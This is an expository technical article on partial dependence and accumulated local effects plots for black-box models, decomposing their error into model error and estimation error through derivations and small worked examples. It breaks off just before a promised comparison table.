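# Estimation error and model error in feature-effect explanations of black-box models

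## What does a feature-effect curve show, and what is it an estimate of?

A feature-effect curve is a graph of how a machine-learning model's predictions change as one of its inputs changes. Analysts draw these curves for models whose inner workings they cannot read directly, either to check what the model does or to learn about the patients, houses or rock samples that the data describe. The two best-known kinds are the partial dependence plot and the accumulated local effects plot, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists both among the most popular techniques for interpreting models. Both kinds of curve are estimates, computed from a limited number of data rows and a model that only approximates reality. Each of these limitations can introduce error, and a reader cannot separate the two errors from the curve alone.

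In supervised learning, a data set has one row per case (a patient, say), with several features, such as age and blood pressure, and an outcome to predict. A learning algorithm uses these rows to produce a fitted model, f̂, which turns any combination of feature values into a prediction. With some models, the fitted numbers are already an explanation. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher who predicts the mathematics grades of students in Portuguese schools from their grades in Portuguese. Her linear regression predicts 10.46 for a student with an average Portuguese grade and adds 0.77 for each additional grade point, which is the effect she wanted to know. She then trains a neural network on all the available features. Its mean squared error on test data is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the linear model,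 but none of its weights corresponds to anything about students.

The network is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow its internal structure, or can follow only part of it. A post-hoc explanation is a description of such a model that an analyst computes after training, often by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. A feature effect is the part of that description that concerns one feature, and it corresponds to the 0.77 in the regression. A flexible model may respond strongly to a feature in one range and hardly at all in another, so a single number is rarely enough and the effect is drawn as a curve.

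### Partial dependence and individual curves

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence (PD) together with a method for building models out of many small decision trees, but he pointed out that it works for any black box. The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a feature and a grid of values for it.
2. Take the first grid value and write it into that feature's column in every row, leaving all other columns as they are.
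3. Let the model predict the outcome for each altered row, and average the predictions.
4. Repeat for the remaining grid values and join the averages with a line.

In symbols, let v be a value of the chosen feature, W the other features, and h any prediction function. The partial dependence of h at v is

PD(v; h) = E[ h(v, W) ],

where E stands for the average over the whole population of W. Nobody has the whole population, so the analyst uses n rows with observed values w₁, …, wₙ and computes

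PDₙ(v; h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ h(v, wᵢ).

In one example, Friedman modelled the income of 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from their answers to 13 other questions. The PD curve for age rises to a maximum at 45 to 54 years and then falls. Friedman centred the plots by shifting each one vertically so that its average over the data was zero. Centring removes the overall level of the predictions but keeps the shape of the curve, which is usually the part of interest.

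The terms in the sum are also worth plotting individually. For a single row i, the function h(v, wᵢ) gives the model's prediction as the chosen feature varies and the row's other features stay fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named these lines individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The PD curve is their pointwise average.

How much the average hides depends on interactions. A feature interacts with others when its effect depends on their values. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2024) states formally that if a feature has no interactions, the prediction function is the sum of one part that depends only on that feature and another that depends only on the rest. All ICE curves for the feature then have the same shape and differ only in height. With interactions,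 their shapes differ too. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome falls by 5 per unit of a feature X₂ when another feature, X₃, is negative, and rises by 5 per unit otherwise. When they fitted boosted trees to these data, the PD curve for X₂ was almost flat, but the ICE curves formed two bundles, one sloping up and one sloping down. The PD curve was an accurate average of the two bundles, but a poor description of any single case.

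Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuilt models' predictions by adding up their feature-effect curves. They proved that the sum of PD curves is the best possible additive summary of a model when the features are independent. The result fails when features are dependent, and dependence also prompted the search for an alternative to PD.

### Accumulated local effects

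Step 2 of the recipe writes the same value into every row, even when it doesn't fit the row's other features. The chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook gives an example with house prices. To compute the PD at a living area of 30 square metres, the analyst sets every house to 30 square metres, even those with ten rooms, so the average includes predictions for houses that do not exist.

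One repair is to average only over houses that really have about 30 square metres, which gives the M plot. But the M plot mixes the effect of a feature with the effects of the features correlated with it. If the model's predicted price increased with the number of rooms and depended on nothing else, the M plot for living area would still rise, because larger houses have more rooms.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in order to avoid both problems. The method uses only nearby rows, as the M plot does, but averages changes in the prediction instead of predictions. For houses of about 30 square metres, it takes the prediction at 31 square metres minus the prediction at 29, with each house keeping its own number of rooms. The full procedure runs as follows:

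1. Cut the range of the feature into K intervals with boundaries z₀, z₁, …, z_K, usually at quantiles so that each interval holds about the same number of rows.
2. For every row in an interval, predict once with the feature at the upper boundary and once with it at the lower boundary, and take the difference.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v.
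5. Centre the resulting curve.

With nₖ for the number of rows in interval k, the curve before centring is

ALEₙ(v; h) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ { h(zₖ, wᵢ) − h(zₖ₋₁, wᵢ) },

where the inner sum covers the rows in interval k and the outer sum stops at the interval of v. The population version, for a smooth function h, replaces differences with slopes and the outer sum with an integral:

ALE(v; h) = ∫ E[ ∂h(z, W)/∂z | X = z ] dz, from z₀ up to v.

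Here X is the chosen feature, and the vertical bar restricts the average to cases in which X equals z. For models without slopes, such as decision trees, the finite differences replace the slopes.

The function h = x₁ + x₂², with x₁ and x₂ correlated, shows why differences help. An M plot for x₁ gives x₁ plus the average of x₂² among rows with that x₁, so the curve includes the influence of x₂. In the ALE calculation, each difference is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²). The x₂² terms cancel, leaving the width of the interval. Adding up the widths gives a straight line with slope 1, which is correct.

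ALE also takes less computation than PD. It requires two predictions per row regardless of the number of intervals, whereas PD requires one per row for every grid value. Apley calculates that PD requires 25 times as many predictions with 50 grid values.

PD and ALE can estimate different curves. Consider h = x₁·x₂, where both features are standard normal variables with a positive correlation. The PD curve for x₁ is zero everywhere, because x₂ averages zero over the population. The ALE curve is a parabola, a multiple of x₁² − 1, because the local slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, and x₂ is typically high among cases with a high x₁. Apley considers it largely academic which curve is more meaningful, since nobody should read a single-feature curve on its own when interactions are that strong. An analyst can therefore judge a PD curve only against the PD of the true relationship, and an ALE curve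 only against the ALE of that relationship. A difference between a PD plot and an ALE plot is not by itself evidence that either contains an error.

### Three curves and two gaps

The true relationship is usually defined as the function f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the expected outcome Y for cases with feature values x. This function is the best possible predictor under squared error. A model that minimises absolute error estimates the median outcome instead, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, so with skewed outcomes even a perfect one would differ from f.

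Both definitions above hold for any prediction function h, and an analyst can average over a population or over a sample. Three curves follow for each method. For PD they are:

- **The true effect**, PD(v; f): the curve of the true function over the whole population.
- **The model effect**, PD(v; f̂): the curve of the fitted model over the whole population.
- **The estimated effect**, PDₙ(v; f̂): the curve of the fitted model over the n rows at hand, the explanation data.

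A plot shows only the estimated effect. Computing the true effect would require f, which is unknown in practice, and computing the model effect would require the exact distribution of the other features. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes these three effects for ALE.

Two gaps lie between the three curves. Model error is the model effect minus the true effect. Estimation error is the estimated effect minus the model effect. They add up exactly:

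estimated effect − true effect = model error + estimation error.

Goldstein and colleagues noted in 2013 that the approximation behind a PD plot is "twofold", because a fitted model replaces the true one and a sample average replaces an integral. Freiesleben and colleagues later introduced the terms model error and estimation error, which they define as unsigned distances. Heiß and colleagues divide each error into a systematic and a random part.

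Model error arises in training, where the algorithm may be unable to represent the true shape, may have too few rows, or may be deliberately set to smooth too much. Estimation error arises later, when the analyst computes the curve from a small set of rows that may not resemble the population, so it would exist even if the model were perfect. The formulas for PDₙ and ALEₙ don't use the outcome Y, so rows without a recorded outcome can still serve as explanation data, even though they are useless for ordinary supervised training. An analyst can therefore sometimes reduce estimation error at little expense, though this leaves model error unchanged.

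The two errors are less separate in practice than in the equation, because many analysts compute the curve on the same data they used to train the model. An unusual training sample then affects both the model and the averaging, which makes the errors statistically dependent.

### A worked example with four rows

Small numbers make the arithmetic visible. Let the true function be

f = x₁ + x₁·x₂,

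where x₂ is independent of x₁ and averages zero in the population. The feature of interest is x₁, which interacts with x₂: its slope is 1 + x₂, so it differs from case to case. Suppose that the learning algorithm gets the interaction exactly right but understates the first term and returns

f̂ = 0.9·x₁ + x₁·x₂.

The analyst has four explanation rows, with x₂ equal to −1, 0, 0 and 2.

Averaging f over the population removes the term with x₂, so the true effect is x₁. The same average of f̂ is 0.9·x₁. The estimated effect averages f̂ over only the four rows, where the mean of x₂ is 0.25 instead of zero, so it is 0.9·x₁ + 0.25·x₁ = 1.15·x₁.

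| Curve | Function | Average over | Result | Value at x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | f | population | x₁ | 2.0 |
| Model effect | f̂ | population | 0.9·x₁ | 1.8 |
| Estimated effect | f̂ | four rows | 1.15·x₁ | 2.3 |

Averaging the individual curves at x₁ = 2 gives the same figure. The model predicts −0.2 for the row with x₂ = −1, 1.8 for each of the two rows with x₂ = 0, and 5.8 for the row with x₂ = 2. The mean of these four predictions is 9.2/4 = 2.3.

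At this point the model error is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 and the estimation error is 2.3 − 1.8 = +0.5. The total error is +0.3, which is smaller than the estimation error alone because the two errors partly cancel. The plotted effect of x₁ is too large even though the model's effect is too small. Centring the curves would not correct this, because the three curves are straight lines with different slopes and a vertical shift does not change slopes.

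The two errors can even cancel completely. If the last row's x₂ were 1.4 instead of 2, the four values would average 0.1, and the plotted value at x₁ = 2 would be 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0. This matches the true value, although the model is as wrong as before. Adding thousands of representative rows would then move the plotted value away from the truth, towards 1.8. This is not a reason to avoid more data, because analysts can't count on the errors cancelling. But it does mean that a plausible-looking curve is weak evidence for a good model, and that a larger explanation sample brings the curve closer to the model effect, though not necessarily to the true effect.

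The original four rows can also illustrate ALE. Suppose the rows with x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 0 have x₁ between 0 and 1, and the rows with x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 2 have x₁ between 1 and 2. Across an interval of width 1, the prediction for a row changes by 0.9 + x₂. The changes in the lower interval are −0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.4. Those in the upper interval are 0.9 and 2.9, which average 1.9. The ALE curve estimated from these rows therefore rises by 2.3 between 0 and 2, while the true ALE rises by 2 and the model's ALE by 1.8. These results match those for PD because x₁ and x₂ are independent and the rows divide evenly between the intervals.

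### Three targets for one plot

Whether 2.3 is a good estimate depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, distinguish three targets for PD. Two are the model effect and the true effect under other names, and the third lies between them.

**The curve of one fixed model**, which they call the model-PD, is the right target when the aim is to understand the model itself. A bank may want to know how its current credit model responds to income, or a developer may be looking for a bug. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a model audit. Model error in the sense used here doesn't matter to an auditor, because if the model understates a feature's effect, the audit should show the understated effect. In the four-row example, an auditor should compare 2.3 with 1.8, and the plot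 is off by 0.5.

**The average curve of a learning algorithm**, the learner-PD, is the average of the PD curves of all the models that the algorithm might produce from different training samples. It shows the effect that the algorithm typically learns from data of this kind and amount. An analyst approximates it by training the model several times on different samples, computing a PD curve for each refit, and averaging the curves. If the refits in the example gave x₁ an average coefficient of 0.95, the learner-PD at x₁ = 2 would be 1.9. Half of the model error of −0.2 would then come from the algorithm's tendency to underestimate the effect, and the other half from the particular training sample.

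Molnar and colleagues show why refitting is useful with a data set of 918 heart-disease cases. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the disease slightly better than logistic regression (a Brier score of 0.125 against 0.130, where lower is better). They used this forest to draw a variant of the PD curve for age that averages over the other features as they occur at each age. The curve rose with age and had a small bump. They then refitted the forest 15 times on resampled data, and the bump was smoother in the average curve, so at least part of it came from the single fit. Someone who saw only the original plot might have looked for a medical reason for the bump. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, have since applied the same distinction between fixed model, learner and ground truth to data with missing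 values, where filling in those values adds another source of error.

**The curve of the data-generating process**, the DGP-PD, is the PD of f itself. It is the target for a scientist who wants to know how the expected outcome varies with a feature in the world and uses the model only as a means to that end. Both estimation error and model error matter to her. In the example, she compares 2.3 with 2 and finds an error of 0.3, which is smaller than the error the auditor finds only because the two errors partly cancel. Averaging over refits brings her closer to the DGP-PD by removing variation due to the training sample, but it cannot remove a bias that all refits share. The learner-PD equals the DGP-PD if the algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its fitted models average to f at every input. Molnar and colleagues concede that this critical assumption is difficult to test. Even the exact DGP-PD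 describes an association, and interpreting it as the effect of changing the feature in reality requires further causal assumptions.

The DGP-PD may also not exist at some points. The function f gives the expected outcome among cases with certain feature values, so it is undefined where the data have zero density, because the population contains no such cases to average over. Molnar and colleagues mention a person two metres tall who weighs four kilograms. There are no such people, so their average blood pressure is undefined rather than unknown. Ordinary PD can still require a value of f for them, because it combines every height with every weight in the data. A fitted model returns some number for the combination, so the model effect and the estimated effect exist and the software draws a smooth line. The true effect is undefined at that point, and so is model error, because it is a difference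 from the true effect.

For combinations that are rare but possible, f has a value, but the algorithm has almost no data from which to learn it. In simulations, f has a value everywhere because the researcher defines it with a formula. With real data, one way to avoid rare or impossible combinations is to average the other features only over values that occur together with v, as in the heart-disease example, though this mixes in the effects of correlated features. ALE also stays close to the observed rows, since it moves each one only to the edges of its own interval. Molnar and colleagues do not reject ordinary PD, because under certain conditions it recovers causal effects, or the relevant properties of a linear process, which the conditional average may blur.

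## How does the total error divide into model error and estimation error?

For a single plot, model error and estimation error add up to the total error, but their squares generally do not add up to the squared total error. In the four-row example, the squares of −0.2 and +0.5 sum to 0.29, while the square of the total error, +0.3, is only 0.09. The difference of −0.20 is twice the product of the two errors. Statisticians usually judge a procedure by its mean squared error, which here is the average squared total error over many imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a new training sample, a new model and new explanation rows. A decomposition of that average has to include the product of the two errors as well as their squares.

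The derivations below look at a single value v of the feature and use a letter for each of the three effects there:

- **T** is the true effect, PD(v; f). It is a fixed number.
- **M** is the model effect, PD(v; f̂). It changes from one refit to the next.
- **P** is the estimated effect, PDₙ(v; f̂). It changes with the model and with the explanation rows.

E_F and Var_F are the mean and variance over the models that the learning algorithm might produce. E_D and Var_D are the mean and variance over explanation samples for a fixed model.

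### The error of the model effect

Molnar and colleagues compared M with T in 2023 and obtained

E_F[(M − T)²] = (E_F[M] − T)² + Var_F[M].

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the algorithm's average curve lies from the true curve. The second is the variance of the individual models' curves around that average. Molnar and colleagues call the result well known and cite 1992 work on neural networks.

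Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) give a short proof in a preprint of *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*. Expanding the left side gives T² − 2T·E_F[M] + E_F[M²]. By the definition of variance, E_F[M²] equals E_F[M]² + Var_F[M], and substituting this gives (E_F[M] − T)² + Var_F[M]. The proof requires T to be the same for every refit but uses no other property of partial dependence, so Golchian and Wright could write the same equation for explanations in general.

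Refits differ mainly because their training samples differ. The preprint also counts randomness in training, such as a neural network's random starting weights. Two models trained on identical rows can therefore still have different PD curves. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a practical version of the split, which fits a model to each of m replicates. The bias comes from comparing the average of the m results with the true value, and the variance comes from comparing each result with that average. The study applied this method to PD plots as well as predictions.

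The equation applies to M, but an analyst plots P. Molnar and colleagues treat the sample average as an additional source of variation and give a separate formula for it. Freiesleben and colleagues also treat the two errors separately, decomposing each into a squared bias and a variance. This leaves open how the parts combine in the mean squared error of the plotted curve.

### The error of the plotted curve

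Heiß and colleagues, in their paper for the xAI conference of July 2026, start from P instead of M. Their decomposition has three terms:

E_F E_D[(P − T)²] = (E_F E_D[P] − T)² + Var_F(E_D[P]) + E_F[Var_D(P)].

The proof takes four steps:

1. Expand the square on the left, which gives T² − 2T·E_F E_D[P] + E_F E_D[P²].
2. Hold the model fixed. The definition of variance then gives E_D[P²] = Var_D(P) + (E_D[P])².
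3. Average this over models. The first part becomes E_F[Var_D(P)]. The second part is the average square of a quantity that differs between models, so it becomes Var_F(E_D[P]) + (E_F E_D[P])².
4. Combine (E_F E_D[P])² with T² and −2T·E_F E_D[P] from step 1. Together they are the squared bias.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the law of total variance. Under this law, the variance of a collection equals the variance of its group means plus the average variance within the groups. Here, each group contains all the curves that one model could produce from different explanation samples. Var_F(E_D[P]) is the variance of the group means, and E_F[Var_D(P)], the **estimation variance**, is the average variance within a group.

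The bias in this equation still mixes the two sources of error. Adding and subtracting the expected model effect, E_F[M], separates them:

E_F E_D[P] − T = (E_F[M] − T) + (E_F E_D[P] − E_F[M]).

The first bracket is the **model bias**, the same quantity as in the 2023 decomposition. The second is the **estimation bias**, the average difference between the plotted curve and the model's own population curve. The two biases are added before squaring, so they can partly cancel, as the errors of a single plot can.

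Nothing so far requires the explanation rows to be independent of the model. The next step does. Suppose the rows come from the population and played no part in training. For a fixed model, each of the n terms in the PD average then has expectation E[f̂(v, W)], which is M. The average of n such terms also has expectation M, so E_D[P] = M for every model. The estimation bias is zero, and Var_F(E_D[P]) becomes Var_F[M], the **model variance**. This leaves

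mean squared error = (model bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

The first two terms are the expected squared model error from 2023, and the third is the expected squared estimation error. For any fixed model, M − T is constant and P − M averages to zero over explanation samples, so the product of the two errors averages to zero and drops out. The errors may still cancel in a particular plot, as they did in the four-row example, but across repetitions such cases balance those in which the errors reinforce each other.

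### From the model's predictions to the model's curve

Model bias and model variance describe curves, while most of what people know about a learning algorithm concerns its predictions. For PD, the link between the two is an average. Writing E_W for the average over the other features in the population, the model bias is

E_F[M] − T = E_W[ E_F[f̂(v, W)] − f(v, W) ].

The expression inside the brackets is the bias of the prediction at one point, and the bias of the curve at v is the population average of these pointwise biases. The derivation only changes the order of averaging. E_F[M] averages first over the other features and then over models, and Fubini's theorem allows the reverse order if the average absolute prediction is finite. In their preprint, Molnar and colleagues use a simpler sufficient condition, that the predictions are bounded.

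If the algorithm is unbiased at every point, its PD curve is unbiased. The PD curve can also be unbiased when the predictions are not, because pointwise biases can cancel in the average. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₁·x₂, where x₂ averages zero, and the algorithm cannot represent interactions and always returns x₁. Its predictions are off by −x₁·x₂, which is zero only when x₁ or x₂ is zero. These errors average to zero over x₂, so the PD curve for x₁ is exactly right, although it would still be a poor forecast for individual cases.

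For the variance, let U be the amount by which a particular refit's prediction at (v, W) differs from the average prediction of all refits there. The model effect differs from its own average by E_W[U], so the model variance is E_F[(E_W[U])²]. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, a case of Jensen's inequality. It follows that

Var_F[M] ≤ E_W[ Var_F[f̂(v, W)] ].

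The variance of the curve at v is thus at most the average variance of the predictions used to compute it. Heiß and colleagues derive this bound, which means that a stable algorithm cannot have a very unstable PD curve, although an unstable algorithm can have a fairly stable one.

How far the variance falls below the bound depends on whether a refit moves predictions for different rows in the same direction. Two rows are enough to see this. If A and B are a model's predictions for them at v, then

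Var(½A + ½B) = ¼Var(A) + ¼Var(B) + ½Cov(A, B).

Let both variances be 1. If refitting always moves A and B together by the same amount, their covariance is 1 and the average also has variance 1, so averaging does not reduce the variance. If their movements are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the variance of the average falls to ½. If they always move by exactly opposite amounts, the covariance is −1 and the average does not vary. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) discusses the same rule for combinations of several models and notes that the covariance can be positive or negative. A PD curve instead averages a single model's predictions over rows.

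Averaging therefore removes instability that affects only certain rows. For example, a decision tree that splits on a slightly different value after each refit may raise some predictions and lower others, and much of these changes cancel out in the curve. But if a small training sample makes the algorithm overstate the effect of age for everybody, the whole overstatement stays in the curve for age.

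The same inequality, applied to f̂ − f instead of U, covers bias and variance together. The expected squared error of the model effect at v is at most the average expected squared error of the predictions at v. If the feature is independent of the others, a low error on test data therefore guarantees a good curve, on average over the feature's values. Otherwise, the test error and this bound average over different cases. A model can then have a low test error and still predict badly for feature combinations that hardly occur in the test set, and these predictions count in full towards the PD curve.

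### An example with three equal parts

The true function is again

f = x₁ + x₁·x₂,

where x₂ now has a standard normal distribution and is independent of x₁. The algorithm gets the interaction right but not the first term. It returns

f̂ = b·x₁ + x₁·x₂,

where the coefficient b varies between refits with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. The analyst computes the PD curve for x₁ from 100 independent explanation rows. At x₁ = 2, the calculation goes as follows.

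The true effect is 2, since x₂ averages zero. A model with coefficient b has an effect of 2b, which averages 1.8 over refits. The model bias is therefore −0.2, and its square is 0.04.

The model variance is the variance of 2b, which is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. This equals the upper bound because a refit with a high b raises the predictions of all rows at x₁ = 2 by the same amount.

The estimated effect is 2b + 2x̄₂, where x̄₂ is the mean of x₂ in the explanation rows. For a fixed model, only x̄₂ varies, and its variance is 1/100, so the estimation variance is 4 × 1/100 = 0.04.

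The mean squared error is 0.12. Its square root, 0.35, is a typical size for the total error of a curve whose true value is 2. With 10,000 explanation rows, the estimation variance falls to 0.0004 and the mean squared error to 0.0804. Using a hundred times as many rows therefore reduces the mean squared error by a third, but reduces the typical error only from 0.35 to 0.28.

Whether this is disappointing depends on which of the three targets the analyst wants to estimate. The table gives the mean squared error at x₁ = 2 for each target.

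| Explanation rows | Target: fixed model | Target: average over refits | Target: true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0404 | 0.0804 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

With four rows, it barely matters whether the target is the model's effect or the true effect, because most of the error is estimation variance. With 10,000 rows, an auditor of the fixed model has an almost exact answer, but a scientist who wants the true effect has a squared error about 200 times as large, and more explanation rows will hardly reduce it.

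Averaging over refits would help the scientist more. Averaging ten models trained on independent samples would reduce the model variance from 0.04 to 0.004. With the same 10,000 explanation rows for all ten, the mean squared error would be 0.04 + 0.004 + 0.0004 = 0.0444, most of it squared bias. In practice, an analyst seldom has ten independent training samples, and models refit on resamples of one data set are too similar to achieve the full reduction.

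We know the size of the three parts here because the example specifies f and the distribution of b. To measure them in a simulation, Heiß and colleagues fit models to many fresh training sets and compute each model's curve on several fresh explanation sets. They estimate the estimation variance by computing the variance among each model's curves and averaging it over models. Subtracting this from the total variance gives the model variance, and comparing the average curve with the known true curve gives the bias. An analyst with a single model and one set of held-out rows can estimate only the estimation variance. Refitting the model gives some information about the model variance, but measuring the bias requires knowing f.

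### The counterparts for accumulated local effects

The three-term decomposition holds for ALE with ALE curves in place of PD curves, because its proof never uses the formula for PD. What changes is the link between the curve and the model's predictions. ALE adds up differences, so its bias and variance depend on errors in differences. Let

Δ(k, W; h) = h(zₖ, W) − h(zₖ₋₁, W)

be the change in the prediction of h across interval k. For any given set of intervals, the model bias of ALE at v, before centring, is the sum over the intervals up to v of

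E[ E_F[Δ(k, W; f̂)] − Δ(k, W; f) | X in interval k ].

The model bias of the theoretical ALE curve is the limit of this sum as the intervals become ever narrower.

An algorithm that is unbiased at every point also gives an unbiased ALE here, but it is enough for the differences in prediction across each interval to be right on average. Suppose a model overestimates the price of every house by 10,000 euros, or undervalues gardens by the same amount in houses of every size. Either error is the same at both ends of a living-area interval, so it cancels in the difference and does not bias the ALE curve for living area. It shifts the whole PD curve up or down, and centring removes the shift.

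The other difference from PD is that ALE averages only over rows with X in interval k. Prediction errors for unrealistic feature combinations therefore add to PD's model bias but hardly to ALE's.

Heiß and colleagues also bound the model variance of ALE. If v lies in the interval with number k(v), counting from the lowest, then

Var_F[ALE_K(v; f̂)] ≤ k(v) · Σₖ E[ Var_F[Δ(k, W; f̂)] | X in interval k ],

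where ALE_K is the population curve for K fixed intervals and the sum runs up to k(v). Jensen's inequality again deals with the average inside each interval. The factor k(v) comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and allows for the worst case, in which a refit makes the same error in every interval and the errors accumulate along the curve.

The example above is such a worst case. If we divide the range from 0 to 2 into k equal intervals and measure the rise of the ALE curve over that range, each difference is (2/k)·(b + x₂), with a variance over refits of 0.04/k². These variances sum to 0.04/k, and multiplying by k gives 0.04, exactly the variance of 2b. If the errors in the intervals were uncorrelated, the variance would be only 0.04/k, which for 20 intervals is 0.002, one-twentieth of the bound. The bound can therefore be very loose for a fine grid, and it is not evidence that model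 variance grows with the number of intervals.

Positive covariance between predictions increases the variance of their average but reduces the variance of their difference. For the predictions A and B at the two ends of an interval, Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). If a refit raises all predictions by the same amount, the uncentred PD curve rises by that amount and the ALE curve does not change.

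Unlike PD, ALE can have estimation bias even on independent rows, because dividing the feature into intervals is an approximation and some intervals may contain no rows.

### What depends on independence

The proofs by Heiß and colleagues require predictions and their differences to have finite means and variances. For ALE, every interval must also have a positive probability of containing a case, and extending the result from intervals to the smooth ALE curve requires a limit on how much the predictions move up and down over the feature's range. Ordinary models with bounded predictions on a bounded range seldom violate the first condition. The proofs also assume that the model is independent of the data used to explain it, which is a more serious concern because computing the curve on the training rows violates this assumption.

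Two independence conditions apply, and only the second can fail. The model effect is defined as an average over a population that is independent of the training sample, so results about M hold however the analyst estimates the curve. Results about P depend on the rows actually used for the explanation, which may not be independent of the training sample. The table shows the consequences for PD.

| Step | When the training rows are also the explanation rows |
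|---|---|
| The mean squared error has three terms | Still holds |
| Total bias is model bias plus estimation bias | Still holds |
| Model bias is the average pointwise bias | Still holds |
| Model variance is at most the average pointwise variance | Still holds |
| Estimation bias is zero | Can fail |
| The second term equals the model variance | Can fail |
| For a fixed model, estimation variance is the variance of its predictions at v, divided by n | Can fail |

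The last three steps can all fail because the trained model reveals something about its training rows. Once the model is known, those rows are no longer a random sample from the population. A nearest-neighbour predictor, which stores its training rows and looks up the most similar one for each new case, is an extreme example. Fixing this model also fixes the rows, so the curve computed on them has no estimation variance. The decomposition instead counts the sampling variation in the second term, as variation between models.

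In the worked example, using the training rows as the 100 explanation rows can make the curve better or worse, because b may then be correlated with x̄₂, the mean of x₂ in those rows. Both have a standard deviation of 0.1. If their correlation is 0.5, their covariance is 0.005, and the variance of 2b + 2x̄₂ is 4 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.005) = 0.12 instead of 0.08. This raises the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.16. If the correlation is −0.5, the errors tend to cancel, and the mean squared error falls from 0.12 to 0.08.

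The three-term equation is still correct in both cases, but its terms have different meanings. If b and x̄₂ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the squared bias is 0.04, the second term is 0.09 and the third is 0.03. The model variance is still 0.04, so interpreting the second term as model variance would give more than twice the correct value.

This version of the example has no estimation bias, because b and x̄₂ enter the curve as a sum. A bias appears when the interaction coefficient also depends on the training rows. Let the model be b·x₁ + c·x₁·x₂, where c has mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 with x̄₂. The estimated effect at x₁ = 2 is then 2b + 2c·x̄₂. The average of c·x̄₂ is the covariance of c and x̄₂, which is 0.005, so the estimation bias is +0.01. This slightly offsets the model bias of −0.2, and the squared total bias falls from 0.04 to 0.0361.

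An estimation bias of 0.01 is small next to the other errors in this example, but the general theory does not guarantee that the bias will always be relatively small. Heiß and colleagues found in simulations that the bias from training rows was negligible in the settings they tried, but they leave a tighter analysis of the dependent case to future work. Even held-out rows that are independent of the model can give a biased estimate of its effect in the population of interest if they come from a different population, such as patients of another hospital.

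## What makes a partial dependence curve imprecise?

When the explanation rows were not used in training, a PD curve has no estimation bias, so its estimation error is all variance. The variance at a given feature value depends on how much the individual curves differ there and how many the analyst averages.

### The standard error of a fixed model's curve

Fix the model and a feature value v. Each explanation row then contributes one number, the prediction f̂(v, wᵢ), which is the height of that row's individual curve at v. The rows are independent draws from the population, so these numbers are independent too, and each has the same variance, σ²(v). The variance of a sum of n independent numbers is the sum of their variances, n·σ²(v). PD divides the sum by n, which divides the variance by n²:

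Var_D(P) = n·σ²(v) / n² = σ²(v) / n.

Heiß and colleagues average this variance, σ²(v)/n, over refits to obtain the estimation variance in their decomposition. Its square root before averaging, σ(v)/√n, is the standard error, the typical distance between the plotted curve and the model's own population curve. Reducing the standard error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many rows. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, cite a rule of thumb that such averages need about 100 rows for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 for 1%.

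The analyst doesn't know σ²(v) but can estimate it from predictions that the plot requires anyway. Molnar and colleagues give the formula, which in the notation used here is

SE(v)² = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ { f̂(v, wᵢ) − PDₙ(v; f̂) }².

The variance estimate divides by n(n − 1) instead of n² because the predictions lie closer to their own mean than to the population mean, so dividing by n² would understate the variance.

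In the four-row example, the predictions at x₁ = 2 were −0.2, 1.8, 1.8 and 5.8, with a mean of 2.3. Their deviations from the mean are −2.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 3.5, and the squared deviations add up to 19. Dividing by 4 × 3 gives 1.58, so the standard error is about 1.26. The actual estimation error was +0.5, less than half of that. With only four rows, the standard error is also a rough estimate. If x₂ has a standard normal distribution, the correct value is 2/√4 = 1.

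The standard error changes along the curve. At x₁ = 1 the four predictions are half as far apart and the standard error is 0.63. At x₁ = 0 the model predicts zero for every row, so the standard error is zero.

None of these calculations uses the true function. Neither the example's model error of −0.2 nor the variation between refits affects the 1.26. Molnar and colleagues build confidence bands from this standard error, but only for readers interested in one fixed model.

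### Vertical shifts and changes of shape

Part of this imprecision is often harmless. Suppose the fitted model is

f̂ = 0.9·x₁ + 3·x₂,

where x₂ is standard normal. The plotted curve for x₁ is 0.9·x₁ + 3x̄₂, where x̄₂ is the mean of x₂ in the explanation rows. A sample with a mean of 0.25 puts the whole curve 0.75 too high, and one with a mean of −0.5 puts it 1.5 too low. In both cases the curve rises by exactly 1.8 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2. Centring the curve over the grid removes the shift, and every sample then gives the same result.

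An interaction changes this. The table compares three models with 100 explanation rows and a grid that runs evenly from 0 to 2.

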